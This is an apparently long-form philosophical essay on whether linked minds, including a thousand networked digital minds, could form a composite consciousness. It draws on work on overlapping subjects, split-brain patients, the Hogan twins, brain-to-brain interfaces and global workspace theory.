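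The largest direct test appeared in *Nature* the following month. Supporters of integrated information theory and of its main rival, the global workspace theory, had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. A group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. Activity at the back of the cortex carried information about what people saw and lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory had predicted. But the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony between areas in this region that the theory also predicted. The global workspace theory did no better, since the burst of activity it predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly missing.

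The experiment tested where conscious activity occurs and how long it lasts. It didn't measure phi or depend on the exclusion postulate, so a success would have provided little evidence about groups. Tononi and Koch's prediction about the fibres between the two halves of the brain is much more relevant, because it concerns a single point at which one mind becomes two. But it would be hard to test, because if a minimal change in traffic along those fibres hardly alters what a person says or does, an observer might notice nothing when the second mind appears.

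## Whether one consciousness can be part of another

Under integrated information theory, a conscious whole never has conscious parts, but the arguments for that rule are weak. Some philosophers think they can reach the same conclusion without a theory of the brain, by asking what makes several experiences belong to one subject. If they are right, no way of linking a thousand conscious minds could make them parts of a larger consciousness while each kept its own consciousness.

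### Unity and overlap

Right now you may see a page, hear traffic and feel the chair under you. There is something it is like to have each of these experiences, and something it is like to have all three together. If three people had one each, nobody would have them together. In *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, Miller (2017) calls a set of experiences unified at a time if there is something it is like to have them together at that time. He calls the set bounded if it is unified and nothing in it is unified with any experience outside it. Your current experiences seem to be bounded, because the feel of the chair is unified with the sound of traffic but not with your neighbour's headache.

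This kind of unity doesn't depend on similarity, since a sound and an itch can be unified. It also concerns a single moment, so it doesn't explain what makes you the same person who woke up this morning.

Two subjects overlap if they share some of the very same experiences. In *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (draft, June 2025), Mørch gives an example in which one subject experiences a colour, a smell and an emotion, and another shares the experiences of the colour and smell but not the emotion.

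Many philosophers think it obvious that an experience can have only one subject. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, replies that wholes and parts often share other properties. When the roof of a car is scratched, so is the car, but there is only one scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver, both are metabolising alcohol, but the process happens once. Treating the properties of a whole and its parts as separate leads to double counting. Someone whose head, torso and four limbs weigh 10 kg each weighs 60 kg, not the 120 kg we would get by adding the weight of the parts to the weight of the whole.

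Roelofs therefore suggests a weaker rule, that two subjects can share an experience only if one is part of the other or they have a part in common. This keeps most of what people mean when they call experience private, because a stranger still can't have your headache.

Roelofs also thinks that experiences belonging to different subjects could be unified. Whenever two experiences are unified, there is an experience of having both, and some subject must have it. So if radio implants unified one of Ann's experiences with one of Bob's, Ann and Bob together, or some larger group that included them, would be a further conscious subject. On this view, linking the thousand minds would produce a composite consciousness if the link unified their experiences, but not if it only passed information between the minds.

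### The combination problem

Philosophers usually discuss whether one consciousness can be part of another in connection with panpsychism. Panpsychists face the combination problem of explaining how, if every particle in your brain has a simple experience, these tiny subjects make up one large subject, you.

James's twelve men, who each think of one word, are the standard illustration. Basile (2010), in *It Must be True*, points out that this case concerns what thoughts are about, while the philosopher Philip Goff's pain example raises a different question. Goff imagines ten tiny things, each in slight pain, that together are supposed to make up one thing in severe pain. Severe pain doesn't feel like any of the slight pains, or like a list of them. An answer to one question may not answer the other. For example, voting can turn many judgments into a group's judgment, but nobody has described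 a procedure that turns many slight pains into a severe one.

In *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs notes that people sometimes present the problem as an argument and sometimes just as a question about how small minds combine. The question is too hard if only the true answer counts, since nobody would have expected the ancient philosopher Epicurus to know how atoms bond before believing in them, and too easy if any speculative answer is enough. An argument is more useful because anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false.

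Miller assumes that every subject's experiences are both unified and bounded, and that no boundary can divide a unified set of experiences. A large subject made of small ones would have such boundaries inside it, so it is impossible unless one of these premises is wrong.

Miller argues against cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious subject and that we are parts of it. Its supporters hoped to avoid the combination problem by starting with one big mind instead of many tiny ones. Miller replies that it is just as hard to see how a big mind could contain small ones as how small ones could add up to a big one. His argument doesn't depend on the size of the subjects, so it applies equally to digital minds, whether or not particles feel anything.

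### The problem of the many

Rejecting panpsychism is not enough to avoid overlapping consciousnesses, because most scientific theories of consciousness also seem to imply them. Mørch shows this with a puzzle that Peter Unger called the problem of the many. If a cloud lost one molecule of water vapour, the remaining molecules would still form a cloud. Those molecules are already there now, so there seem to be as many clouds in the same patch of sky as there are ways to leave out a few molecules.

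If the part of your brain responsible for consciousness has a billion neurons, it contains a billion smaller systems that each leave out one neuron, and about 5 × 10^17 that each leave out two. These systems overlap almost completely, and any theory on which having a certain structure is enough for consciousness, such as global workspace theory, seems to imply that they are all conscious now.

The same puzzle arises for groups. If the thousand minds form a conscious network, it would probably still be conscious after losing any one member. It contains a thousand networks of 999 members and 499,500 networks of 998.

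Theorists can avoid this by adding a rule that only one of any set of overlapping candidates is conscious. Mørch suggests that it could be the largest, the most complex or perhaps the smallest. The choice hardly matters for an ordinary brain, where the candidates are nearly identical, but it matters a great deal for a composite mind. The whole group is conscious and its members are not if the rule picks the largest candidate, whereas there is consciousness only within the members if it picks the smallest. An argument that overlap is impossible would show that theorists need such a rule, but not which rule is correct.

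### Coffee in Naples and Edinburgh

In his argument against shared experiences, Basile assumes that an experience is nothing more than the way it feels, and that the way it feels depends on the experiences that occur alongside it. He suggests that coffee in Naples tastes different from coffee in Edinburgh because the colours, sounds and smells of the two cities affect the taste.

Suppose one of the thousand minds tastes coffee, and a composite subject has the same taste together with everything the other members see and hear. The taste should feel different within this larger set of experiences than it does to the member alone. If an experience just is the way it feels, a taste that feels different is a different taste, so the shared taste would have to differ from itself.

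Basile finds this contradiction in James's 1909 lectures, where it led James to give up the logic of identity. Basile thinks it more reasonable to give up the idea that experiences can be shared, although he also has doubts about how far an experience depends on its context.

Roelofs accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and still finds a mistake. If the way the coffee tastes depends on which experiences the taste is unified with, then it doesn't matter which of those experiences the member has. The taste is a single experience, unified with the sights and sounds in the composite subject, so it has the same character for the member as for the whole. The view of Naples therefore affects how the coffee tastes to the member, even though only other members see it.

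This removes the contradiction, but it is hard to imagine being that member. Roelofs compares it to the way we perceive things as present without sensing them directly. When you look at a cup, you see it as having a back, although the back is out of sight. The comparison helps a little, but you know about the back of the cup, whereas the member might have no idea why the coffee tasted as it did.

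### Mørch's argument

Mørch thinks Basile's argument is powerful but depends too much on a disputed claim about context. She builds on Miller instead, starting from the idea that no part of a unified experience seems to be unified in the way the whole is. What you see and what you hear are different in kind, but there is no border between them like the one between your experiences and your neighbour's. To show that this must be true of every possible experience, she considers what a subject could be.

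One view, which philosophers associate with Hume, is that a subject is only a bundle of experiences. Unity is the obvious candidate for what holds the bundle together, but the bundle also needs a limit. If the smell of coffee, the warmth of a cup and the sound of rain were unified with one another and also with an ache in your foot, the subject would have all four experiences, and the first three would be only part of it. So a subject must be a set of experiences that are unified with one another and with no others.

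Let A be the smell of coffee, B the warmth of the cup and C the sound of rain. Suppose a larger subject has all three and a smaller one has only A and B.

1. For the larger subject to exist, A and B must be unified with C.
2. For the smaller subject to exist, A and B must not be unified with anything else, including C.
3. So A and B would have to be both unified with C and not unified with C, which is impossible.

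The same reasoning rules out two subjects who share A while each has something that the other lacks.

The alternative, which philosophers associate with Descartes, is that a subject is a thing distinct from its experiences. It might be like a container that holds them or an object that has them as properties. Mørch accepts that overlap involves no contradiction on this view. A single experience of smelling coffee could belong to two subjects. Neither would notice the other, because you can't tell from having an experience who else has it.

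Her objection is that we have no good reason to believe in subjects of this kind. Hume pointed out that when we look inward, we find experiences but nothing that owns them. Kant's followers reply that we need an owner to explain why our experiences are unified, but a bundle of experiences held together by unity explains this too. A separate owner is therefore an unnecessary kind of thing, and giving an experience a second owner adds another one.

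This part of the argument is weaker than the part about bundles. It gives us a reason not to believe in overlapping subjects unless something requires them, but doesn't show that they are impossible. A functionalist who already had grounds to think that both a whole and its parts were conscious could reply that those grounds require overlapping subjects. Mørch says there is no independent confirmation of overlap. There is no direct evidence of it, but the functionalist's case is indirect.

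### Ways around the contradiction

One way to avoid the contradiction is to suppose more than one kind of unity. A and B could be unified with C in one way, to form the larger subject, and with each other in another way, to form the smaller one. Mørch answers that we know only one kind, which we find in ourselves and imagine in others, and that we can't form any positive idea of a second. If the second kind felt exactly like the first, they would be the same kind.

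Our failure to imagine something is only modest evidence against it, especially for minds built very differently from ours. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* argues that there could be 1.34 conscious subjects, or a system with no fact about whether it is one subject or seventeen. On that view, subjects may come in whole numbers only because of how vertebrates happen to be built, and the unity of our own minds may not be a good guide to every possible mind. But a defender of overlap who proposes a new kind of unity still needs to give some account of what it is.

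Roelofs's *Combining Minds* (2019) drops the requirement that a subject be bounded, so any set of unified experiences is a subject, whatever else it is unified with. This removes the contradiction but makes subjects very common. The smell (A), the warmth (B) and the rain (C) give four subjects with two or more experiences each: AB, AC, BC and ABC. Your experience of half of what you see would be a subject, and so would your hunger together with one sound.

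According to Mørch, Roelofs makes this easier to accept by adding that most of these are subjects only in a minimal sense, with a point of view but not the organised psychology of a person. Each of the thousand minds, however, has an organised psychology, with its own memories and projects. So Roelofs's definition is more attractive for a group of minds than for pieces of an ordinary person's experience.

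Mørch replies that we can't conceive of experiences that are unified with one another and with nothing else but belong to no subject. We can easily conceive, however, that your current visual experiences, which are also unified with your auditory ones, are not a subject by themselves. She takes this difference as strong evidence that boundaries are part of what makes a subject.

It seems to be good evidence that a bounded bundle is always a subject, but it is weaker evidence that every subject is bounded, and the contradiction depends on that second claim. Mørch grants that we might also be able to imagine your visual experience being a subject. A defender of Roelofs could add that your visual experience would seem the same to you whether or not it was a subject.

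Miller's solution is to make unity relative to a subject. Suppose a cosmic subject has experiences numbered from 1 upwards, and you have only 17, 18 and 19. Experience 19 is unified with 99 for the cosmic subject but not for you, because you don't have 99. Your experiences can therefore be bounded for you and also unified with many others for the larger subject.

Miller's solution makes unity relative to a subject, which captures the natural thought that experiences are together for somebody. But it seems to require a subject to be more than its experiences, because otherwise unity would have nothing to be relative to. Mørch concludes that Miller has gone back to treating subjects as separate from their experiences. Miller partly concedes this in a note, where he says his solution is probably not open to philosophers who think a subject is identical to its experiences.

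Miller also considers dropping the requirement that a subject's experiences be unified. The thousand minds might then form one "scattered" subject that has all their experiences but never has them together. He rejects this because nobody can imagine what it would be like. It would also be hard to say how a scattered subject differed from a thousand separate ones.

### Conscious parts without shared experiences

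Mørch's contradiction arises only if the whole and its parts share experiences, and a conscious group need not share any with its members. In Block's nation of people with radios, a citizen might be bored while pressing a button that helps the artificial body to feel pain, but the boredom would not be part of the pain. If the nation has experiences at all, they could form one bounded bundle, and each citizen's experiences could form another that doesn't overlap with it.

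The same goes for the Anthead, if its experiences are something new, like James's hundred-and-first feeling. In each case, the whole physically contains its parts, but its experience does not contain theirs.

Mørch claims that unified experiences can't have unified experiences as parts, and infers that conscious physical systems can't have conscious parts. This inference assumes that the whole feels whatever its parts feel. The assumption is natural for panpsychists who want to build our experiences out of those of particles, but functionalists don't need it. Mørch herself considers a similar separation between part and whole when she asks what would be left of cosmopsychism if overlap is impossible. The cosmic mind might have holes where our minds are, or our minds might be outgrowths that belong to the universe but not to its mind.

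A critic could still object that it is wasteful to suppose that the same physical activity produces two sets of experiences. But this argument from simplicity is no stronger than the similar one for the exclusion postulate. So even if Mørch is right about bundles, a thousand conscious minds might still make up another conscious mind, as long as it shared none of their experiences.

### When minds fuse

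Panpsychists who hold that our experience arises from smaller experiences, but don't want to say that subjects share experiences, can adopt the fusion view, which the philosopher William Seager and Mørch have both defended. On this view, the particles in a brain lose their separate consciousness when they combine. The many small subjects become a single large subject, so the large subject does not have to contain them.

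The view needs an account of when fusion happens. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* suggests that integrated information theory could help, since on that theory one mind replaces many as soon as the whole has more phi, the theory's measure of integration, than they do. This would identify when fusion happens, but not explain why the small experiences should give way to a large one.

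Miller thinks panpsychists lose their main advantage if they accept the fusion view. Many of them adopted panpsychism because they couldn't see how consciousness could emerge from matter that lacked it. The fusion view needs strong emergence too, because the new consciousness doesn't follow from the old ones. Mørch agrees that fusion involves strong emergence, but she thinks panpsychists could rule out overlap without strong emergence if they adopted a theory on which a large consciousness consists of simple experiential properties. Only a structure with the maximum of some further property would then be conscious as a whole. Someone who isn't a panpsychist could believe that digital minds fuse without settling this dispute.

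If the thousand minds fused in this way, they could still be component minds with beliefs and aims, though without experiences of their own. We can't use arguments about unity at a single moment to settle whether the old subjects would come back if someone cut the link, because that is a question about identity over time.

### Counting a pain that two subjects share

Others have argued that overlap can't be right because it has absurd moral consequences. The philosopher Trenton Merricks observed that if persons overlap, some of them consist partly of your hair, so a haircut would kill them. This isn't a serious problem for overlapping consciousness, because hair plays no part in producing experience. Jonathan Simon's version is harder to answer. If every large enough collection of your neurons is a subject, someone with more neurons contains more subjects, so hurting that person seems worse.

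Mørch doesn't think these arguments would persuade anyone already open to overlap, since they rely on moral intuitions that may be no more reliable than the intuition against overlap. She also cites a 2024 reply by Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who suggested that the number of experiences matters morally, not the number of subjects who have them. A pain shared by a billion overlapping subjects is still one pain, so a person with a bigger brain doesn't count for more.

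This reply seems to give the wrong answer when two people are mostly separate. Suppose Ann and Bob share one pain with a badness of 10, while Cara and Dev have separate pains with a badness of 6 each, and there is only enough medicine for one pair. If we count subjects, Ann and Bob's pain has a total badness of 2 × 10 = 20, and they should get the medicine. If we count experiences, their total is 10, compared with 6 + 6 = 12 for Cara and Dev, who should get the medicine instead. That looks unfair to Ann and Bob, who are both in severe pain.

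Roelofs and Sebo answer that much of what is bad about a pain comes from its effects on the rest of someone's mind, such as the fear it causes and the plans it disrupts. Suppose the shared sensation accounts for 2 of the 10 units, and the other 8 come from distress that each person feels separately. Ann and Bob's total is then 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, so they get the medicine after all. The billion subjects in one brain share both the sensation and the distress, so their total is still 2 + 8 = 10.

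This answer depends on these assumptions about distress. If a pain is bad mostly because of how the sensation itself feels, the total for Ann and Bob falls back towards 10. One could also object that pain matters only because it is bad for whoever feels it, so a pain with two subjects is bad twice. But even if that objection succeeds, it shows at most that overlap would have surprising moral consequences, which would not rule out its existence.

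### One pain and a thousand minds

Suppose all thousand minds are conscious and the dial is at its highest setting. One member is hurt, and the link makes the pain immediately available to everyone. The views differ on whether the whole could be conscious alongside its members, and on how many pains there would be.

| View | Could the whole be conscious alongside its members? | The pain |
|---|---|---|
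| Subjects are bounded bundles (Mørch) | Only if it shares none of their experiences | Up to a thousand matching pains |
| Subjects are bundles without boundaries (Roelofs) | Yes | Possibly one pain with many subjects |
| Unity is relative to a subject (Miller) | Yes | Possibly one pain with many subjects |
| Subjects are distinct from their experiences | Yes, but at a cost in simplicity | Possibly one pain with many subjects |
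| The minds have fused | No, it has replaced them | One pain with one subject |

If one pain has a badness of 10, a thousand matching pains have a total badness of 10,000, while a single pain in a fused mind still has a badness of 10. The badness of a shared pain could fall anywhere between these figures, depending on how much of the distress the members also share.

The design of the link could help show whether the members share an experience or have copies of it. If the link writes a copy of the hurt member's state into every other member, each has its own version, and Roelofs's rule gives no reason to think that they share an experience. If all thousand minds use a single running process as part of themselves, they have a part in common and could share an experience, according to the views in the table that allow sharing. The members couldn't tell the difference by comparing their reports,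 because each would report the same pain in either case.

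## Split brains, joined twins and proposals for linking minds

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. Both halves keep working, so these "split-brain" patients provide some of the best evidence about how the number of minds in a system depends on the links between its parts. If cutting the connection created a second mind, a similar connection between two people's brains might merge their minds.

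### What split-brain patients say and do

The connection is a band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons cut only this band in some patients, and in others they also cut smaller bundles that join the two halves, or hemispheres. The structures deep beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, remained intact in every patient.

Patients seemed so ordinary after the operation that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* recounts how he looked for the answer in cats and monkeys. He and his colleagues cut both the callosum and the point where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. They covered one eye while an animal learned a task, then moved the cover to the other eye. The animal usually had to learn the task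 again, because the hemisphere now receiving signals from the open eye had received none during the first training.

In experiments with humans, the patient stares at a central point while a word or picture appears briefly to one side. Anything to the left of the point goes to the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Anything to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

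*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the classic experiments, in which patients could name a picture shown on the right but said they had seen nothing when it was shown on the left, even though their left hand could pick out the matching object. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand, but never reports a hot dog.

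In another experiment, researchers showed Joe's right hemisphere a digit and taught him a guessing game. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number all along and used the game to find the word for it, even though the game looks like one mind helping another.

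Other results fit the idea of two separate minds less well. Patients can accurately report, with either hand or in speech, whether and where a flash appeared anywhere in view. So when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. Most patients can't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides match, but they can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would join up if extended, and whether two dots, one on each side, appear to be a single moving dot.

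The way a patient responds also matters less than the classic experiments suggest. In a 2017 study by Yair Pinto and colleagues, one patient was better at matching pictures on the left and better at matching pictures to words on the right. It made no difference whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. If each hemisphere had its own mind and controlled only its own hand, the left hand should have done better than the right hand or speech with pictures on the left.

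Information might still cross through the deeper structures that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over both arms, though researchers don't know how much. One hemisphere might also give the other subtle cues, such as a tiny eye movement towards the place where something appeared. Patients have often had years to learn such tricks by the time researchers test them.

*Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching things on opposite sides but felt very confident about his answers. He could combine what was on the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly, step by step. The study proposes that the callosum normally does this quickly and without conscious effort, and that a slower, deliberate route survives the surgery. DDC's misplaced confidence is also a reason not to rely on patients who say they feel no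 different since the operation.

### How much of the link is enough

Bekir and colleagues tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. Each test had one version that a single hemisphere could do alone and another that required both to cooperate. For example, a blindfolded patient named objects such as scissors or a spoon by touch. The left hemisphere could do this alone if the object was in the right hand, but needed information from the right hemisphere if it was in the left. A patient counted as disconnected on a test if they succeeded at the first version but did no better than chance at the second.

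The surviving part of BT's callosum mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected him to pass only the visual tests. He showed no signs of disconnection on any test, including those of touch and language, but the three other patients did.

The result comes from one man, BT, and the comparison is slightly uneven because he had his first tests almost six years after his operation, while the others had had between six months and just under three years to adapt. Still, it suggests that a small part of the usual link can be enough for a brain to act as a whole, and that the number of connections may matter less than whether the brain has had time to learn to use them.

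### Two minds, one mind or something in between

On one interpretation, each hemisphere of a split-brain patient has its own mind, and the two cooperate so well that nobody notices in daily life. They share a body and a past, and the patient only has to look around for both to see the same things. Critics reply that a conscious right hemisphere should have made itself known, since it can recognise a photograph of the patient's face and follow fairly complicated instructions. Some also object that this interpretation implies two conscious hemispheres in everyone, even before surgery. It doesn't, because the surgery might create the second mind, as integrated information theory predicts.

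Alternatively, there may be a single mind whose information is no longer integrated. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. They also mention experiments in which people with intact brains followed several moving objects at once. Each hemisphere tracked only the objects on its own side, yet people seem to experience all the objects together. So a single mind may not need to integrate all of its information. The comparison is limited, however, because people with intact brains can easily compare a shape on the left with one on the right.

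A third suggestion is that the hemispheres have two minds that share some experiences. Both minds might share an experience of where a flash appeared, while only one experiences what it looked like. This fits the evidence that information about a stimulus's location crosses between the hemispheres more easily than information about its identity. But the evidence would look the same if each mind had its own experience of the location. Mørch also thinks two minds can't share an experience without contradiction.

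De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether a person with a split brain has one mind or two, and suggest asking both hemispheres to make a free choice at the same time. Each could pick one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a brain scan could reveal both choices. If the hemispheres chose independently and had no favourites, they would agree about a quarter of the time, and they would agree on all of twenty trials less than once in a trillion attempts.

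Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence against a single decision-maker. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because two minds with the same memories might like the same things, or one might pick up the other's choice through the deeper structures. Surgeons now rarely cut the whole callosum, so few new patients may be available to test.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. They have different personalities, but each can apparently report some of what the other senses. Their family has said that each can see through the other's eyes. In a 2011 magazine article by Susan Dominus, the family also described Krista eating ketchup while Tatiana, who dislikes it, tried to scrape the taste off her tongue.

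The published evidence for these accounts is thin. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's paper *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* cites Dominus's article, a television documentary and two papers by philosophers, but none of these is a controlled study of what each twin senses. A basic test would be to show one twin random pictures while the other, blindfolded, tried to name them. Researchers would have to rule out whispers and small head movements, since the twins have had all their lives to learn each other's cues.

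Even perfect scores wouldn't show that the twins share an experience. When Krista eats ketchup, the signal from her tongue might cross the bridge and produce a second taste in Tatiana, much like Krista's own, or a single taste might belong to both of them. In either case, both girls would say they tasted ketchup. Their different reactions don't rule out a shared taste, because two people could share a taste and differ only in whether they like it.

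A detailed brain scan could show whether both tastes depended on the same tissue. If they did, we would still need a theory to determine whether that tissue produced one experience or two, and no such theory has enough support to settle the question.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson show how both answers can become awkward. They imagine a box that does most of the thinking for 200 robots. Each robot has 999,999 experiences that arise in the box and one of its own, such as a faint circle at the edge of its vision. Suppose someone switches off the 200 private experiences. If this leaves only one mind, 199 minds have disappeared because of a barely noticeable change. If there are still 200, nothing about their experiences distinguishes them. Saying that each robot has its own copy of the 999,999 experiences doesn't help much, because the same activity in the box would then have to produce each experience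 200 times.

### When there may be no exact number

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think we should stop assuming that there is always an exact number of minds. They return to the puzzle of two minds slowly joined into one, and add that anyone who rules out a gradual change must claim that no way of joining any two minds could produce an in-between stage.

To show what such a stage might be like, they imagine two aliens whose brains share a small piece of tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two minds. Now suppose the aliens share a million experiences, all unified with one another except that the experience of a green dot is not unified with the experience of a red dot. This seems to be one very slightly divided mind. If the first arrangement slowly turned into the second, somewhere in the middle neither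 "one" nor "two" would be a good answer to how many minds there are.

Many people object that they can't imagine being partly one mind and partly two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, since we would have to imagine, in one unified experience, what it is like for experiences not to be unified. This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the limits of imagination, but it doesn't answer Mørch, whose objection comes from what she thinks a subject is. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also assume that consciousness depends on features that come in degrees, whereas integrated information theory always gives an exact number.

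If they are right, it might be misleading to say that a thousand minds linked at a middle setting of the dial form "about 500" minds, because that suggests 500 ordinary minds side by side. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare such a system to a complicated sky, where mapping how the clouds clump together is more useful than counting them. A map of the thousand minds could show which plan together, which share memories and which are still mostly separate.

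### Growing two minds together

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose merging minds on purpose. The simplest method would be to connect two brains directly, as the corpus callosum connects the two hemispheres of one brain. They expect this to work like split-brain surgery in reverse, producing one mind with access to everything either brain knew. They also expect that mind to have only one focus of attention, because they believe separate trains of conscious thought would interfere with each other in the same brain tissue.

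They prefer to use an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that a person would carry and gradually learn to think with. The plan depends on three assumptions:

- **One general method:** Most areas of the cortex process information in roughly the same way, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds of different methods. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area learned to represent what the animals saw.
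- **A known mechanism of attention:** Neuroscientists understand fairly well how areas of the cortex come to focus on the same thing, so engineers could make an exocortex join in.
- **Movable memories:** The cortex can already transfer information between its areas. For example, new memories depend at first on a deeper structure, the hippocampus, and gradually become established in the cortex.

Attention works through a mechanism called biased competition. If you see a vague shape in the dark, one group of neurons might represent it as a dog and another as a bush. Barking supports the "dog" group, which wins and influences other areas until most of the cortex represents the same dog. Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex, a device connected to the brain, to become part of a mind if there are enough connections for each to influence which representations win in the other. The brain and the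 device would first have to learn what each other's signals meant, which could take months or years.

Once two people had each grown used to an exocortex, they could connect the devices. An economist and a physicist might then notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. If the devices had a standard interface, even strangers could exchange images and ideas straight away, much as strangers who share a language can talk. With fuller integration, each person could access the changes in memory caused by the other's thinking.

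This shared memory doesn't require a shared train of thought. If activity in the two brains competed freely across the link, a single focus of attention would probably emerge. But Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could keep several trains of thought separate while letting them all draw on the same memories. At the dial's highest setting, a thousand digital minds could therefore have one focus of attention or a thousand, depending on the link's design. A composite mind whose members remain minds seems more likely if each member keeps its own focus of attention and also contributes to a shared one.

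The proposal is speculative, and Sotala and Valpola say they skip over many practical problems. It also relies on the view that split-brain surgery produces two minds. If a split-brain patient still has one mind because of the deeper structures, connecting only the cortices of two people might not produce a single mind. Two adults' brains have also spent decades learning to represent the world in different ways, whereas the halves of an ordinary brain develop together from the start.

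The number of connections is another obstacle. The callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that merging minds would take at least millions of connections. Their example of existing technology was an implant with 96 electrodes that let a person control a robotic hand. The callosum has more than two million times as many fibres. BT's case suggests that a merged brain might need fewer connections than a full callosum provides. If his remaining centimetre was about a tenth of the callosum, and the fibres are spread evenly along it, he kept 20 to 25 million. Even this very rough estimate is about 200,000 times the number of electrodes in the implant.

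Digital minds would avoid most of these physical difficulties. Sotala and Valpola point out that if two brains ran as programs on the same computer, adding a connection between them might be no different from adding one within either brain. Engineers would still have to work out which connections to add and give the minds time to learn to use them.

### What people have sent from brain to brain

Experiments with people have transmitted far less than these proposals would need. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a 2019 system that linked three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see the screen, and each decided whether to rotate a falling block. Electrodes on their scalps detected the decisions, which a computer sent over the internet to a "receiver" who couldn't see the screen. A magnetic device delivered each answer by stimulating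 the visual area at the back of the receiver's brain. The receiver combined the two answers and used scalp electrodes to rotate the block or leave it. The senders then saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

Each sender chose between two options, so each answer carried at most 1 bit. With two senders and two rounds, the receiver got at most 4 bits about each block. The stimulation reached the visual cortex without passing through the eyes, but it worked like a very short text message, and the receiver had to know in advance what it meant.

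Lyreskog and colleagues classify technologies for linking minds by how directly they act on the brain and how fully information flows in every direction. BrainNet is direct, but most of its information flows one way. They suggest that existing devices may produce "connected minds" rather than collective ones. That seems right, and it shows that directness isn't enough to create a collective mind. If the receiver has to interpret each signal before using it, the people are still communicating much as they would by speaking.

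### A workspace for a thousand minds

Global workspace theory offers a more detailed account of what linked minds would need to become one conscious mind. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version based on the brain. According to the theory, the brain's specialised processes work unconsciously and compete to put information into a workspace that can hold very little at once. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of them for use in speech, memory, planning and action, and this availability makes it conscious.

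In one well-known experiment, people concentrating on a basketball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. The theory's explanation would be that their eyes registered the gorilla, but the information lost the competition. Sotala and Valpola describe similar findings about weaker and stronger signals. A signal may stay within one area of the brain and never reach awareness. If it reaches neighbouring areas, a person can report it if asked immediately but soon forgets it. People remember it later only if it activates the whole cortex.

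For the thousand minds to have a workspace of their own, the link would need a limited capacity. If it passed on everything, each member would receive 999 streams of thought, and nothing would stand out as what the group was thinking about. If the workspace instead broadcast ten items a second and the members took equal turns, each would contribute once every 100 seconds. The dial's highest setting, which makes everything immediately available to everyone, may therefore be worse for a shared consciousness than a lower setting that limits what gets through.

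The members would also have to compete for access to the workspace. In a brain, stronger signals tend to win, but component minds have their own aims and might exaggerate the importance of their ideas, much as a panel member can vote against her own belief to get the result she wants. Biased competition suggests a partial solution: an idea could gain strength from other members' support, so that no single member could force it into the workspace.

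The winning item would then have to be **broadcast to all** members, and each member would have to be able to use it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether reaching 85% of the processes that could use the information would be enough, or just over half. They also ask what to say if some items reach one cluster and others reach another. The theory gives no exact threshold, which is one reason they think there may be no exact number of minds.

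Finally, members would need a **common internal code**. Neurons in one brain learn to work with one another's signals as they develop, but a thousand minds built or copied by different people might each represent the same flower differently. Translating directly between every pair, in both directions, would take 999,000 translators (1,000 × 999). With a common code, each mind would need only one translator for sending and one for receiving, or 2,000 in total.

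A group could meet a simple version of all four conditions with an online noticeboard that displayed one message at a time. Members could vote on which message to post, and everyone could read it in a shared language. Few people would think this made the group conscious. A supporter of the theory could say that a real workspace must also be fast and feed directly into each member's thinking, but the theory has no standard yet for how fast or how direct it must be.

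It is also unclear whether the members would stay conscious themselves. De Haan and colleagues think the theory implies two minds in a split-brain patient, because each hemisphere has its own centre for broadcasting information. By the same reasoning, each of the thousand minds would stay conscious as long as it kept its own workspace. The theory as usually stated does not rule out an additional workspace for the group, so it seems to allow a conscious whole with conscious parts.

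### Looking for a collective self

In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) proposes to test whether a group of communicating agents can develop a self. He takes a functionalist view and suggests that consciousness arises when agents that each see part of the world have to agree on a common picture of it. On this view, experience would belong to the group's shared way of describing itself, not to any one agent.

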